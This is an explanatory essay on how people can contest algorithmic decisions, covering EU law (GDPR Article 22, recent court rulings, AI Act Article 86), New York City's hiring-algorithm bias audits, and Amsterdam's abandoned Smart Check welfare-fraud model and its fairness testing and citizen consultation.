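Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law allows them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

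Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exclude a lender whose loan officers can overrule the model. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The agency can therefore be subject to Article 22 even when the lender issues the refusal.

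A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. Editing one's own record shows something similar. If the company claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

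Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people adversely affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems have the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers systems for credit, hiring and public benefits, among others, and applies even if the decision was not fully automated.

The original start date was 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But those rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so a company could argue that the Article 86 right has no practical effect until they apply.

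An explanation helps someone prepare to challenge a refusal, but it does not reverse the refusal. Hollanek and colleagues wanted their compliance tool for the AI Act to cover complaints. They cite the scholar Sara Ahmed's view that people who are harmed should not also be responsible for putting the harm right.

Individual explanations also don't reveal patterns across thousands of decisions. To find those, outsiders need records they can examine independently. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes this kind of examination from explaining how a system works. It also notes that outsiders tend not to trust a company's internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

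### New York's published bias audits

New York City tried to make such evidence public. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent audit of the tools every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tools.

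The audits report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that select candidates, the ratios compare selection rates. For tools that give scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median. No particular ratio is required, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing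 audit breaks the law.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits. They found 116 in 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this does not mean that most ratios were low.

A job applicant who found an audit might not be able to tell whether it described the employer she had applied to. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the company that posted the audit. Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and one generated scores with a random number function. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

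Missing data made the ratios even less informative. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all x missing applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 20 applicants have not given their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women would be between 40/120 and 60/120, depending on how many of the 20 were selected, and the impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

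For scoring tools, the required audit compares the shares of men and women who score above the median, which may miss disparities among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit's impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 18 of them are men. The impact ratio for interviews would then be 0.11.

Even a perfect audit would not show an applicant her own score or why the tool rejected her. Under the city's rule, employers must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but need not offer one. DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out," which suggests a stronger right than the rule provides.

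Applicants who complained often made no progress. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. When auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

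The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This is weak reassurance, because most test complaints were misrouted. The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits for employers, expect more consistent enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained staff, money and a new research division, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Better enforcement would put more audits online, but applicants would still need other evidence to challenge their own rejections.

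### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

In Amsterdam, people contested a model before the city used it on anyone. Caseworkers screen every welfare application and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications.

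Over six years, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations, describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

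They also had to choose a fairness measure. Both the city and its critics worried most about investigations of people who had done nothing wrong, so the city chose the false positive share:

False positive share = people wrongly flagged in a group / everyone in the group

This is not the false positive rate, which divides by the people who should not have been flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

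| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, the same kind of reversal as in the COMPAS dispute. The city argued that the last measure was mostly about the efficiency of the predictions, not the burden on vulnerable groups.

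The city's measure also had a drawback. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have passed the test, but it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

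The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 100 earlier investigations of people with Western nationalities found 40 faulty applications, and 100 investigations of people with non-Western nationalities found 60. If each faulty Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each faulty non-Western case as 0.83, both groups count as having about 50. The developers would also count faultless Western cases less and faultless non-Western cases more. The model is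 then less likely to associate facts common among non-Western applicants with faulty applications.

After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and false positive rates differed more between full-time parents and other people. The city had not tried to correct for parenthood.

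In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It mostly led to more investigations, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the threshold for flagging suited the training cases but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This does not explain why the bias changed direction.

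The city's summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to that summary, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives much more detail and has published its data, but the data came from analyses that the city ran. The city could not fully reproduce some of those results. The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, which a fair comparison would require.

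"Inconclusive" may be a reasonable description of the gap between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If wrongful flags were more common, chance would be a less likely explanation.

The project's manager wanted about another year of testing. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

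Screening went back to the caseworkers, although the city's own analysis had found them biased as well. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and one that avoided dealing with human bias. The city promised a report on that bias but repeatedly postponed it. The public Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than the existing process does. The entry marks the system as out of use but does not mention the pilot's results.

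### Which objections were statistical?

Long before the pilot, the city asked for advice from its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council told the city to stop the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, later reached the same conclusion. The table sorts the main objections by what could have answered them.

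| Objection | What could answer it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Using age and similar facts builds in bias (Participation Council) | Statistics, in part | The city removed age and some other variables |
| Correcting for nationality may miss migrant women and other combinations (de Zwart) | Statistics | Tests by nationality and sex separately could not rule this out |
| Nobody had shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk (de Zwart) | A trial, plus a judgement about acceptable risk | The accounts of the pilot conflict |
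| The city would process too much personal data to find few irregularities (Participation Council) | Statistics, plus a judgement about privacy | The city took more care with data but continued |
| The public had no democratic control over such systems (Participation Council) | A political decision | The city council heard about the pilot only in the month planned for its launch |
| A city should not judge people by predictions from past behaviour (de Zwart) | A political decision | The alderman's decision did not depend on it |

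The privacy objection combines the two kinds. The Participation Council pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, or about 30 in every 1,000. Caseworkers flagged 7%, or 70 in every 1,000. Even if those 70 included every fraudulent applicant, about 40 of them would have committed no fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which might otherwise leave people in debt. The two sides can use statistics to work out how many people an investigation would disturb, but not to decide how many it is acceptable to disturb for each error found.

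Hilde Weerts, a Fairlearn developer, made a similar point about fairness methods in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, she still thinks well-made algorithms might be acceptable in some fraud cases but doubts they are always worth the expense.

Other objections were to the welfare system itself, and a better bias test would not have answered them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, readily agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with heavy paperwork, officials' distrust of claimants, and benefits that had not kept up with living costs. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

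### Consultation without power

The Participation Council could advise the city but not stop the project. Critics say that consultation without power mainly makes a system look legitimate. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when people have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. Amsterdam fits this description quite well, since the council asked the city to stop and the city removed some variables and carried on. The city now says on its research platform that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm, although the participants' main advice was not to use it.

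One reply is that advice can matter without a veto. The Participation Council's objections changed the model, and its letter gave politicians and journalists an argument they could use later. According to the platform, the city council's eventual concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. Another reply is that 15 unelected people should not be able to overrule an elected government. The project's manager thought the group would never have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. If so, a veto would have prevented a trial that also exposed the caseworkers' bias.

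The second reply would be stronger if elected representatives had made the decision. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said members were "being informed" about a project that had been under way for years, not asked to vote on it. So a benefit recipient who objected to Smart Check in 2022 had no forum where anyone was considering whether to use it at all.

The alderman ended Smart Check after the pilot left doubts about discrimination, not because of the council's advice. The team had continued earlier because the reweighted model passed its bias test, so the project would probably have gone ahead despite the council's letter if the pilot had raised no such doubts. There was a way to bring statistical objections to someone who could act on them, but political objections depended on officials choosing to listen.

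A city can keep the final decision with elected politicians and still give affected people some power. It could let those people help choose what the bias tests measure and what result would end a trial. It could also require the city council to vote in public before the model processes any real applications. Politicians would have to publish their reasons if they rejected the affected people's advice. An objection to the whole project would then reach people who could stop it before it began, though this would not guarantee a better decision.

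In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. The municipality explained that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and its decision does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent benefit recipients, with no regulation setting out how.
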